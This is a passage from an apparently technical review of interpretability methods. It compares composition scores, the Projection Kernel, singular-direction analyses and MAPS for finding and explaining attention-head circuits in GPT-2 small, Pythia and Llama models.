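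Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that the composition score depends on arbitrary features of how the weights are written:

- TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights in a simpler form without changing its output, and this changes the composition scores substantially.
- If we stretch some directions of the stream, and adjust every matrix that reads or writes them to compensate, the product of two heads' matrices stays the same but their norms change, and so does the score.
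- In GPT-2 small, the norms of QK matrices fall with depth and those of OV matrices rise. V-composition scores tend to be lower when the product of the two norms is larger, with a rank correlation of −0.386.

The second objection applies to PK too, because stretching the stream changes the angles between subspaces. Like the composition score, PK is unaffected only by rotations of the stream. The third objection is hard to interpret, since multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change the composition score. If large norms go with low scores, something else must vary with the norms, such as how much a few singular values dominate.

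### How well the scores find the IOI heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures on all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers of GPT-2 small. They labeled 36 of the 144 heads, starting from the IOI classes and adding heads that scored high as previous-token or induction heads. They then ranked the pairs by each measure and checked how near the top of each ranking the labeled heads appeared.

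They summarize this with PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of heads found so far that have a label, and recall is the share of labeled heads found so far. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.25 because a quarter of the heads have labels.

| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
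| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score from W_O and W_Q, W_K or W_V alone | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

(The last two are general measures of how similar two matrices are.)

The composition score does little better than chance on average, and only its K version clearly beats chance. This gives quantitative support to Merullo and colleagues' negative result. PK does much better on queries and keys. Some of its highest-scoring pairs make sense, such as the S-inhibition head L8H10 with the name mover L9H6, and the previous-token head L4H11 with induction heads.

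For values, PK performs close to chance and much worse than the two general measures. Only one of its 20 highest-scoring output-to-value pairs joins two labeled heads. The duplicate-token and induction heads act on the S-inhibition heads through values, so PK's top pairs leave out that step of the IOI circuit.

PK also beat the composition score on average in two other small models, by 0.268 to 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and by 0.251 to 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The simplified composition score, which uses W_O with only one of the later head's matrices but still gives more weight to strong directions, reached 0.224 and 0.222. So in these two models, at least half of the improvement came from leaving out the other matrices, and only the rest can come from treating all directions equally. In GPT-2 small, leaving out matrices accounts for about 30% of the improvement.

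Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, PK and the composition score give similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.885 for queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186. This matters because researchers normally look only at the highest-ranked pairs.

But much of the drop would happen with any two imperfectly correlated measures, because a pair selected on only one measure must be lower on the other. If both measures were normally distributed with an overall correlation of about 0.87, the same selection would reduce it to roughly 0.2 or 0.3. The result for values therefore needs little further explanation. For queries and keys, the strongest connections do seem to differ between the two measures.

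The larger problem is that Yamagiwa and colleagues judged the scores against labels from IOI and from attention patterns, and didn't run new interventions to check whether high-scoring pairs interact. They acknowledge that the composition score may pick up real connections that matter for other tasks, but a head that does something important outside IOI counts as a mistake in this test.

The labels also apply to individual heads rather than to the connections between them, so ranking a pair of labeled heads highly counts in a measure's favor even if neither head affects the other. For example, PK gives a high score to L10H7 and L11H10, the two negative name movers. The score could be high because one head feeds the other, or just because both deal with names. Finding out which would require patching the path between them.

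### L4H7

PK did lead to one new observation. For each head, Yamagiwa and colleagues identified the later head and the earlier head that gave the highest PK. L4H7 was the most common later head for values and the most common earlier head for keys. It therefore seems to read from directions that many earlier heads write to, and to write to directions that many later heads read.

The weights led them to examine L4H7, which they guessed was an identity head. They confirmed this from its attention pattern by running the model and measuring how much each position attended to itself.

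L4H7's contribution remains unclear. An identity head can pass on what earlier heads wrote at its position, but the residual stream already carries those outputs forward. Yamagiwa and colleagues say that separating the head's effect from the residual stream's would take further analysis. A mean ablation of L4H7, compared with ablations of other heads in its layer, would at least show whether the model depends on it.

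### Ranking connections from activations

Running the model makes the IOI connections much easier to find. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) find them without ablation or patching. They run the model once on a prompt and hold the attention weights and MLP activations fixed at their values from that run. Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, each attention score and each value vector is a sum of contributions from earlier components, if layer normalization's scaling also stays fixed. They start from a chosen head and divide credit among the earlier components in proportion to these contributions, separately for queries, keys and values.

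They tested this on 100 IOI prompts, starting from the heads at the receiving end of each known connection and ranking the earlier heads, apart from those in layer 0:

- For the queries of name movers, S-inhibition heads appeared in the ranking every time, with a median rank of 1.
- For the values of S-inhibition heads, duplicate-token heads appeared 95% of the time and induction heads 96%, with median ranks of 1 and 2.
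- For the keys of induction heads, previous-token heads appeared 98% of the time, with a median rank of 3.

The rankings also differ between queries and keys, which agrees with path patching. For the keys of the same name movers, S-inhibition heads appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10.

These figures aren't directly comparable with PR-AUC. Chen and colleagues have a considerable advantage because they start from a head already known to receive the connection and use prompts from the task in question. Still, their method recovers the connection into the S-inhibition heads' values, which neither Merullo and colleagues' whole-matrix scores nor PK could reliably find.

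A K-composition score can also be high when the earlier head has no effect on where the later head attends. Suppose the earlier head attends only to the first token throughout a text and writes the same vector at every position. Through the keys, it adds the same amount to all of the later head's attention scores, which changes nothing after the softmax. For this reason, Chen and colleagues measure how strongly a component affects a later head's attention by the standard deviation of its contributions across positions.

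To compare these strengths with causal effects, Chen and colleagues used Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted one component's output from the input to all later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within layers, the rank correlation between this damage and the component's total strength ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. This is strong evidence that the two are related, but they chose five components per layer to cover the full range of strengths, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The test also adds up a component's influence on all later heads, so it doesn't check individual connections.

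A large contribution also doesn't imply a causal role, as the heads in layer 0 show. Chen and colleagues left these heads out of the main ranking, and including them makes some of the ranks worse. To find out why, they compared the IOI prompts with similar prompts in which no name occurs twice. In layers 2 to 6, the heads that path patching had identified appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the repetition. Layer 0 heads appeared about as often as before, so they seem to contribute to every prompt, whether or not a name is repeated.

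This comparison works only if there is a matching prompt without the task. Chen and colleagues had no such prompt when they studied a circuit for comparing numbers, so they couldn't separate the two kinds of contribution. Leaving out layer 0 isn't a general solution either, since that layer contains the duplicate-token head L0H1, which matters for IOI according to path patching.

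## Singular values and the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small

Whole-matrix composition scores turned out too noisy to recover the IOI circuit, so Merullo and colleagues split the heads' weight matrices into singular components and scored each component separately. The OV and QK matrices of a GPT-2 small head have 64 components each. Starting with the components that have the largest singular values would have been a mistake when looking for the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name mover L9H9.

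### Reading a spectrum

The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values, from largest to smallest. Researchers take a large singular value as a sign that its component is strong, and so probably important. They take a few large values followed by many small ones as a sign that the head works in only a few dimensions. If one value dominates, they may conclude that the head does one simple thing.

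The plain rank doesn't help with the second conclusion, because it counts a tiny singular value the same as a huge one. Two common substitutes are:

```
stable rank     =  (σ1² + σ2² + ... + σn²) / σ1²

effective rank  =  exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i ),   where p_i = σ_i / (σ1 + ... + σn)
```

Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. Effective rank measures how evenly the singular values divide their total. Both equal n if there are n equal non-zero singular values, and both equal 1 if there is only one.

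In between, stable rank and effective rank can disagree badly. The previous section used a head with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1. Its stable rank is 1.63, but its effective rank is about 53. If we compute the shares from squared singular values, as some people do, the effective rank is about 9.7. The choice of formula therefore determines whether we describe this head as working in a few dimensions or in most of its 64.

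A bigger problem is that none of these numbers takes the inputs into account. Take this matrix:

```
W =  | 10   0 |
     |  0   1 |
```

Suppose the inputs have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.01 along the first coordinate and 3 along the second. The outputs then have spreads of 0.1 and 3, so the output is 30 times smaller along the direction with the larger singular value. The stable rank of W is 1.01, which correctly suggests that only one direction matters much, but the larger singular value belongs to the wrong one. Weighting W by the input spreads, as in the section on distance to the identity, gives singular values of 3 and 0.1, and the larger now belongs to the second direction.

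### Splitting the S-inhibition heads

The S-inhibition heads act on L9H9 through its queries, so Merullo and colleagues split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 components and computed a Q-composition score between each component and the whole QK matrix of L9H9.

Write a component as σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, where v_k is the direction it reads and u_k the direction it writes. The singular value appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the composition score, so it cancels:

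```
score of component k  =  ‖W_QKᵀ u_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖
```

The score depends only on the direction the component writes and how strongly L9H9's queries read that direction, not on the spectrum of the sending head.

This also helps explain why scores for whole heads are so noisy. The squared score of a whole head is the average of its squared component scores, weighted by the squared singular values. Suppose all 64 singular values are equal, 63 components score 0.036, the level expected by chance, and one scores eight times as much. The whole head then scores only about 0.05. If the important component has a small singular value, it raises the head's score even less.

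In L8H6, component 2 (the third-largest singular value, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the mean of the head's components. For comparison, the largest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. One or two components also stood out in each of the other S-inhibition heads, including component 6 of L7H9 and component 1 of L8H10.

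So far this evidence comes only from weights. To test whether the components carry the inhibition signal, Merullo and colleagues edited the model:

1. Set one singular value of a head's OV matrix to zero, which deletes that component.
2. Rebuild W_O and W_V from the remaining components.
3. Run the edited model on IOI sentences.
4. Measure the inhibition score, which is L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". It is 1 if all the attention is on "Mary" and −1 if it is all on "John".

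Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it had little effect in L7H3. Each edit removed only one of the 256 components across the four heads. If all 256 contributed equally, deleting one would lower the score by about 0.4%.

### The largest singular values

The most informative experiment kept one component in each of the four heads and removed the other 63.

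| Components kept in the S-inhibition heads | Average inhibition score |
|---|---|
| All 64 in each head | about 0.7 |
| The best-composing one in each head | about 0.3 |
| The one with the largest singular value in each head | 0.04 |

Four of the 256 components preserved over 40% of the score, while four others, ranked strongest by singular value, preserved about 6%. A researcher who summarized each head by its top singular component would have discarded nearly all of the inhibition signal.

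The 0.3 may overstate how well the weights alone would have done. Merullo and colleagues describe the components they kept as the top-composing ones that affect the inhibition score, so they may have used the results of the deletions to choose them. The 0.04 doesn't have this problem, because choosing the largest singular value follows a fixed rule.

A single component can write only along one line, so one number describes its output on any sentence. Merullo and colleagues used 100 IOI sentences in which the correct name comes first and 100 in which it comes second. They replaced the output of L8H10 with its component 1 direction, multiplied by a number they chose. Moving this number one way made L9H9 attend less to the first name, and moving it the other way made L9H9 attend less to the second. The component therefore signals which position to avoid, whatever name is there. Random heads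 and components with other functions did not have this effect.

Patching the inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical IOI sentences reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and made the model switch to the other name in 35% of cases. A direction optimized for this purpose with gradient descent reached 111.5% and 45.1%, so the directions from the weights did nearly as well.

The same directions also matter outside IOI. In another task, the model reads a shopping list, then the same list with one item missing, and has to name that item. Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition components to values based on the correct answer's position, which raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. This shows the directions can control what L9H9 retrieves, but the 86% isn't a fair measure of what the model can do alone, because the intervention uses the answer's position.

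### Connections with another function, and none at all

A high component score doesn't show what a connection does. Component 0 of L8H3 also composes strongly with L9H9, but deleting that component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, L8H3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next. They then built 84 pairs of test sentences. The head attended to "pork" much more after "I see the pork. I am eating" than after "I see the pork. I am drinking".

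They used the weights to find a connection between L8H3 and L9H9 that nobody had described, but they had to run the model to find out what it might do. They suspect that L8H3 passes L9H9 information about which words are relevant enough to copy. When they added L8H3's component 0 direction to the residual stream, L9H9's attention to the expected words rose slightly on average, but the effect varied across examples.

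The method also clearly fails on the K-composition between the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, where no component stood out. Merullo and colleagues left key composition out of their main experiments. One plausible reason for the failure is that this connection has to convey which of 50,257 tokens came before. That probably takes many directions, none of which would score far above the rest. An inhibition signal needs only one direction because it only has to distinguish the first name from the second.

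L3H0 fits this explanation. The head detects duplicate tokens, and whether a token is a repeat is again a simple signal. Two of its OV components (1 and 2) compose with the S-inhibition heads far more than the others do. On long sequences of random tokens, these two components separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

### Learning which directions matter

Merullo and colleagues relied on a circuit that others had already mapped. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead selected the directions by optimization. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the MLP matrices, and gave each singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with mask 1 receives its normal input, while one with mask 0 receives the input from a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer. In the QK matrices,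 the mask only scales the direction. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while using as few directions as possible.

On IOI, the masked model kept about 9% of the directions and reached 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. It gave the same answer as the full model 77% of the time. On a pronoun task ("So David is a really great friend, isn't"), it kept about 3% of the directions and reached 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. The third task was to complete a year so that it is later than another year. The masked model did not reproduce the full model closely on this task, matching its answer only 33% of the time, though a different answer can still be correct because many years are valid.

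The pronoun task contains a real counterpart to the matrix W. Direction 0 of L11H7 has by far the largest singular value (22.07) of the OV directions that Ahmad and colleagues list, and it writes towards "herself", "her" and "she". Its mask was almost exactly zero, although from the weights alone it looks like the main source of feminine pronouns.

| Direction | Singular value | Mean activation, "he" prompts | Mean activation, "she" prompts | Difference × singular value | Mask |
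|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H7, direction 0 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| L10H9, direction 0 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| L11H8, direction 6 | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 3.6 | 1.00 |

The activation is the input's component along the direction the head reads. For L11H7, the activation is nearly the same whether the sentence is about a man or a woman. Multiplying the difference in activation by the singular value gives the difference in what the head writes, which is about 20 times as large for L10H9 as for L11H7.

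The near-zero mask on the L11H7 direction shows only that the model can distinguish "he" from "she" without that direction. Deleting the direction could still do harm, because that would also remove the vector of length about 17 that it writes on both kinds of prompt. A mask of zero, like a mean ablation, leaves that constant vector in place.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the gender directions causally. They replaced each direction's activation with its average on prompts of the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. On "he" prompts, 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions became "she", but on "she" prompts only 4.7% changed to "he".

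When they multiplied the change by five, all the predictions flipped in both cases, and they describe the control as perfect. The results without amplification are more informative. These directions were chosen partly because the unembedding turns them into pronoun logits, so a large enough push along them at the end of the model is bound to change the pronoun. The unamplified swap tests whether the directions' normal variation is enough to decide the answer, and for "she" prompts it mostly isn't.

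### Singular directions in attention scores

The same gap between singular values and signals appears in QK matrices. If u_k is the query-side direction of component k and v_k the key-side direction, the attention score (ignoring biases) is a sum of 64 terms:

```
x_iᵀ W_QK x_j  =  Σ_k  (x_iᵀ u_k) · σ_k · (v_kᵀ x_j)
```

A component's contribution is the product of its singular value σ and the two tokens' projections onto its singular vectors. A component with a large σ therefore contributes nothing if either projection is zero.

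Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, computed these terms for GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts. They looked at cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token other than the first. In each case they discarded the largest set of terms that summed to zero or less and kept the rest as the signal. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often only two or three.

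The number of directions a head used depended on its job. L8H6 consistently used about six, and the previous-token head L4H11 mainly used one. L3H0 used a broad range, as we would expect from a head that has to compare whole token identities, although its OV side can still write the result in two directions. When these heads were not attending strongly to a token, the terms that mattered came from an entirely different set of directions. Ranking components by singular value can't capture this change, because the ranking is the same whether or not the head is attending strongly.

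To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella started at the three name movers and looked for earlier heads that wrote along the directions in use. The most frequent connections they found involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known IOI heads that the trace could have reached, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69.

They then removed or doubled individual signals in the residual stream. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of unused directions from the same head. With some exceptions, removing a signal made the model worse at IOI and doubling it made the model better. These interventions changed the residual stream very little, and the cosine between its values before and after a change at a single receiving head was generally above 0.999.

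In one of the exceptions, removing signals just before they entered L9H6 lowered the head's attention as expected but improved the model's performance. A direction can therefore control where a head attends even when that attention does not help the model answer correctly.

Franco and Crovella (2025) define the tracing problem more precisely in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends to a token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those components hadn't written to that subspace. A softmax depends on differences between scores, so they use relative attention. The paper's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines this as a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. It is positive whenever the token gets more than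 an equal share of the attention. They also found signals that send attention to the first token.

Relative attention is a linear stand-in for the softmax, and it included components that weren't needed. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the actual attention weight. They treated each pairing of an earlier component with one singular direction as a separate candidate, and removed the candidates with the greatest estimated effect until the attention weight fell below a threshold. The average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shrank from 205 nodes to 85, and from 639 connections to 154. Most signals used a single singular direction.

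This removal is a calculation about one head's attention, done without rerunning the model. It supports the claim that a signal made the head attend to a token, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on that signal. To test this, Franco and colleagues ablated some of the signals on IOI. They report that these ablations often had a measurable effect.

### Why singular directions might match features

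There is no obvious reason why the singular vectors of a weight matrix should correspond to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained one head to attend when the query contained one feature and the key contained another. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features.

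They also proved when this should happen. The columns of X are the feature vectors that can appear in the query, and x₁ is the one the head responds to. Under their assumptions, the trained matrix has rank 1 and its query-side singular vector is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁. If the features spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points exactly along x₁. Otherwise it tilts away from directions where the other features are concentrated.

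Features in real models are unevenly spread. When Franco and colleagues made their toy features as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. That is far above chance, but a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so a singular vector may only roughly match the feature's direction.

For the heads examined from a known IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, one to four singular directions were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention to a token. The directions with the largest contributions often had some of the smallest singular values.

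Their control is the most direct evidence that the spectrum doesn't determine whether attention comes from a few directions. They randomly rotated the singular vectors and left the singular values unchanged. The rotated matrix had the same spectrum, stable rank and effective rank as the original, but the attention no longer came from a few directions.

### Near-equal singular values

Interpreting singular vectors one at a time carries a further risk. If two singular values are exactly equal, the decomposition doesn't determine the individual vectors. Suppose both equal σ. Their joint contribution to the matrix is

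```
σ ( u1 v1ᵀ + u2 v2ᵀ )
```

We can rotate u1 and u2 within their plane, rotate v1 and v2 by the same angle, and get exactly the same matrix. Software returns one of these pairs, but nothing about the head makes it the right one.

If the values are close without being equal, the vectors are well defined but fragile. L9H7 is a good example. In the pronoun study, its direction 0 has a singular value of 9.23 and writes towards "their" and "they", while direction 1 has a singular value of 8.87 and writes towards "his" and "he". Written in terms of these directions, this part of the OV matrix is diagonal. Now add a small amount δ off the diagonal:

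```
| 9.23    δ  |
|  δ    8.87 |          tan(2θ) = 2δ / (9.23 − 8.87)
```

The singular vectors turn by the angle θ. If δ is 0.18, about 2% of the larger singular value, they turn by 22.5 degrees, and each direction becomes a mixture of "they" and "he". If the second singular value were 1, the same δ would turn them by only about 1.3 degrees. In general, how far the vectors can turn depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values. The plane that the two directions span moves much less if the other singular values are far from these two.

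A little further training changes a model's weight matrices, and researchers can also change them when preparing them for decomposition. Ahmad and colleagues, for instance, add the biases to each matrix before they decompose it. In their decomposition, the two L9H7 directions have distinct sets of pronouns, which is some evidence that the split is meaningful in this model, but not that "direction 1" would mean the same thing after fine-tuning.

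The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because reversing both u and v leaves the component unchanged. We therefore can't interpret a positive activation without knowing which way the output direction points.

It is safer to treat components with nearly equal singular values as a group. Rotating the vectors within the group changes neither the sum of their squared composition scores nor the effect of deleting the whole group, so neither result depends on which vectors the software returned. A mask over single directions does depend on them, because it can only scale fixed axes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this restriction.

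The rotation control in Pythia-160M mixed all the directions at once, so it doesn't show whether individual directions within a group with nearly equal singular values are meaningful. Rotating only the directions within such a group would test this. If attention still came from equally few directions afterward, there would be no reason to name each direction in the group separately.

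## Predicting what a head does from its parameters alone

Merullo and colleagues found a connection from L8H3 in the weights, but singular directions come without labels, so they had to run the model to learn what the connection might do. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) instead chose an operation first, such as mapping a country to its capital, and then looked for heads whose weights carry it out. They applied their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), to 20 such operations in six models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. They then compared the results with the heads' outputs on real prompts and with the effect of removing the heads.

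### The relation score

MAPS starts from the full OV circuit, but in every model except Llama 3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva pass the token embeddings through the first MLP. This is similar to the effective embedding that McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7. In the 70B model, they got better results from raw embeddings.

To score a head for a relation, they do the following:

1. Collect word pairs that express the relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and keep those in which both words are single tokens.
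2. For each pair, take the head's effect on every logit when it attends fully to the source word, and rank the vocabulary by that effect.
3. Count the pairs whose target word is among the top k tokens.

```
relation score = (pairs with the target in the source's top k) / (all pairs)
```

For most relations k is 10, and for copying it is 1. For the Llama models, which have a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens and often several tokens for one word, the values are 25 and 3. Suppose a head ranks "Paris" 3rd for "France", "Cairo" 8th for "Egypt" and "Sofia" 40th for "Bulgaria". With k = 10, only the first two pairs count, so the head scores 2/3. The same count with the circuit's sign flipped is used to find heads that suppress a relation.

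A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. For the 45 country-capital pairs available for Llama, that means at least seven pairs. Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones almost never reach this threshold, even though it seems lenient. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices reached it, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. No random matrices reached it in the other five models.

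The copying test that Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers is close to a special case of the MAPS score. MAPS can detect operations off the diagonal, which the eigenvalue score can't, but neither MAPS nor the name-mover test measures how strongly a head writes.

A head with a high score for one relation may also have other functions. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the classified heads had relations from more than one of four categories (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation). In Llama 3.1 70B, 11% did.

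### Comparing the score with head outputs

Elhelo and Geva tested whether the scores predict what heads write by running the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at the source word, converted it to logits, and checked whether the target was among the top k. This gave each head a second score, which they correlated with the original score across all heads. They did this once with the head forced to attend only to the source word, and once with its normal attention.

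| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.95, 0.65 | 0.88, 0.45 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Suppressing the attended token | 0.97, 0.71 | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.88, 0.85 |
| Country to capital | 0.98, 0.88 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.88 |
| Word to last letter | 0.61, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.39 |

(Each cell gives the correlation with forced attention, then with normal attention.)

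The correlations measured with forced attention test less than they seem to, because both scores use the same OV matrix and the only real difference is their input. One score uses a token's embedding, and the other uses the residual stream that reaches the head. A high correlation shows that the embedding is a decent substitute for the residual stream, but not whether the head would ever attend to the token.

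With normal attention, the correlation for copying in Pythia 6.9B falls by half. This may be partly because the test measures the head's output at the source word, while many copying heads copy later in the text, when they attend to that word. Such a head could copy well and still get a low score on this test.

Attention head L8H11 in GPT-2 small shows how much the prompt matters. Its score for copying names, computed from the weights alone, is 0.88. When the model runs on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head scores only 0.23, but it scores 0.92 on a prompt containing examples of copying ("John-> John; Donna-> Donna;" and so on). Someone who tested only the first prompt would probably have dismissed the weight-only score as wrong.

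Besides the three name movers, MAPS classified 21 heads in GPT-2 small as name copiers, including L8H11. Six of the 21 are backup name movers. The other 15 have no name-moving role in the IOI circuit, but their two scores correlate at 0.94 when attention is restricted to the name. These heads seem to copy names when they attend to them, but that isn't evidence that the IOI task needs these heads.

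These correlations are computed over every head in a model, and most heads have nothing to do with any given relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 70 of 1,024 heads have a score above zero for copying names. The correlation of 0.95 for that relation therefore largely reflects a few heads that score high on both measures and hundreds that score near zero on both. It is weaker evidence that MAPS can correctly order two heads with middling scores.

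Elhelo and Geva point out that some of the low correlations belong to relations that no head implements strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best head for mapping a worker to a workplace (chef to kitchen) scores 0.10, and the correlation is 0.44. But weak implementation can't be the whole explanation, because the best head for homophones scores 0.08, and the correlation for that relation is 0.85.

The scores carry over to words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, although the relation score uses only single-token words. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation for multi-token words was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it was up to 0.13 lower.

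### Removing the heads

Elhelo and Geva next tested whether the models need these heads. For each relation they wrote a prompt that requires it, such as "The capital of France is", and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt. They removed more and more heads until none with a score above zero remained or they reached a cap of 250 heads in Llama 3.1 70B and 150 in the other models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, and also measured the damage to control tasks that involve other relations.

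These are the results for six relations in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 heads:

| Relation | Highest head score | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.83 | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97, 0.83 |
| Country to capital | 0.87 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Country to language | 0.67 | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92, 0.92 |
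| Object to superclass | 0.52 | 119 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88, 0.85 |
| Word to first letter | 0.95 | 250 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94, 0.89 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.33 | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

A relation score can correctly predict what heads write and still be a poor guide to which heads the model relies on. The score predicted what heads write both for copying names and for mapping an object to its category (tiger, animal). For the category relation, the correlation was 0.75 with forced attention and 0.76 with normal attention. Removing the name-copying heads destroys the model's ability to copy names. But removing the category heads lowers accuracy by three points, or about two of the 62 test pairs, which is no more than it falls on the control tasks.

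The experiments also removed many more heads than were classified. Only 14 heads in this model pass the 15% threshold for copying names, and 13 pass it for object to superclass. The other 191 and 106 heads removed, respectively, had lower scores, sometimes perhaps from a single pair. The name-copying result therefore supports the claim that a positive score is informative, but it doesn't show that the 14 classified heads are the ones that matter.

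The damage is not always specific to the target task, either. For name copying, average accuracy on the three control tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.83 with a wide spread, so accuracy on at least one of them fell sharply. For copying ordinary words, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.68 on the task itself and from 0.97 to 0.75 on the controls. Random heads are also a lenient comparison, since they may write much less than heads that score well.

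### Why removal matters for some relations and not others

The number of heads removed doesn't explain the contrast, because removing 118 heads was enough to ruin the model's knowledge of capitals. The strength of the best head doesn't explain it either. The highest-scoring head in the table maps words to their first letters, yet removing 250 such heads lowered the model's performance on that task by only eight points.

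More plausibly, the model has other ways of getting the answer. Given "A tiger is a kind of", earlier layers may already add "animal" to the residual stream at the position of "tiger". A later head can then copy "animal" to the end of the sentence. Its OV matrix doesn't need to turn "tiger" into "animal", so its relation score could be zero, and the experiment would not remove it. Elhelo and Geva zeroed heads only at the last position, so the computation at "tiger" was also unaffected.

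The model has fewer ways to copy a name. Only attention can move information from one position to another, and a head that moves a name usually has to write that name. This would explain why MAPS finds the right heads for name copying, but it is a guess. Patching the residual stream at "tiger" could test it by showing which heads carry the change to the end of the prompt.

The guess also has to explain why accuracy fell by 55 points for capitals but only 6 for languages, even though the prompts are nearly the same ("The capital of France is" and "The official language of France is") and the numbers of heads are similar. If the guess is right, Llama 3.1 70B computes a country's language earlier than its capital, or by a route that depends less on the OV matrices of single heads, but the experiment doesn't test this.

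The object-to-superclass result also depends on the model. The same experiment lowered accuracy from 0.78 to 0.39 in Pythia 12B, from 0.78 to 0.37 in Pythia 6.9B and from 0.71 to 0.32 in GPT-2 xl, though in GPT-2 xl accuracy on the single control task fell almost as much, from 0.71 to 0.41. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell only from 0.74 to 0.66. The experiment removed 5–8% of heads in the three older models but only 2–3% in the two Llamas, which may explain some of the contrast, because the Llamas had more of their heads left to do the task. But the share removed doesn't always determine the size of the drop, since removing 19 heads from Llama 3.1 8B, under 2% of the total, cut its accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22.

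Researchers can also start from the causal evidence and look at the weights afterwards. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) did this for prompts that forbid Llama 2 to use a certain word. Patching identified 28 attention heads and seven MLPs that matter for obeying. The most important heads had suppressive OV circuits, which push down the attended token more than other tokens. The ten most important gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the rest. However, some irrelevant heads behaved much like relevant ones, so searching for the behavior would also have found heads that the task doesn't need.

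### Descriptions written by a language model

The relation score can find only operations that someone has listed. To look for others, Elhelo and Geva picked the 30 tokens that each head's OV matrix stretches most relative to their original length. They listed the top five outputs for each token and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps historical figures to years, such as "Napoleon" to "1800".

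GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, with higher rates in the middle and upper layers. Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. These cases amount to about 17% of all heads, so the share with a real pattern is probably closer to 45% than to 62%.

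Elhelo and Geva didn't run the models to check the descriptions, so the head that maps "week" to "month" may do so whenever "week" appears in the input, or hardly ever.

### Reading small networks without a recipe

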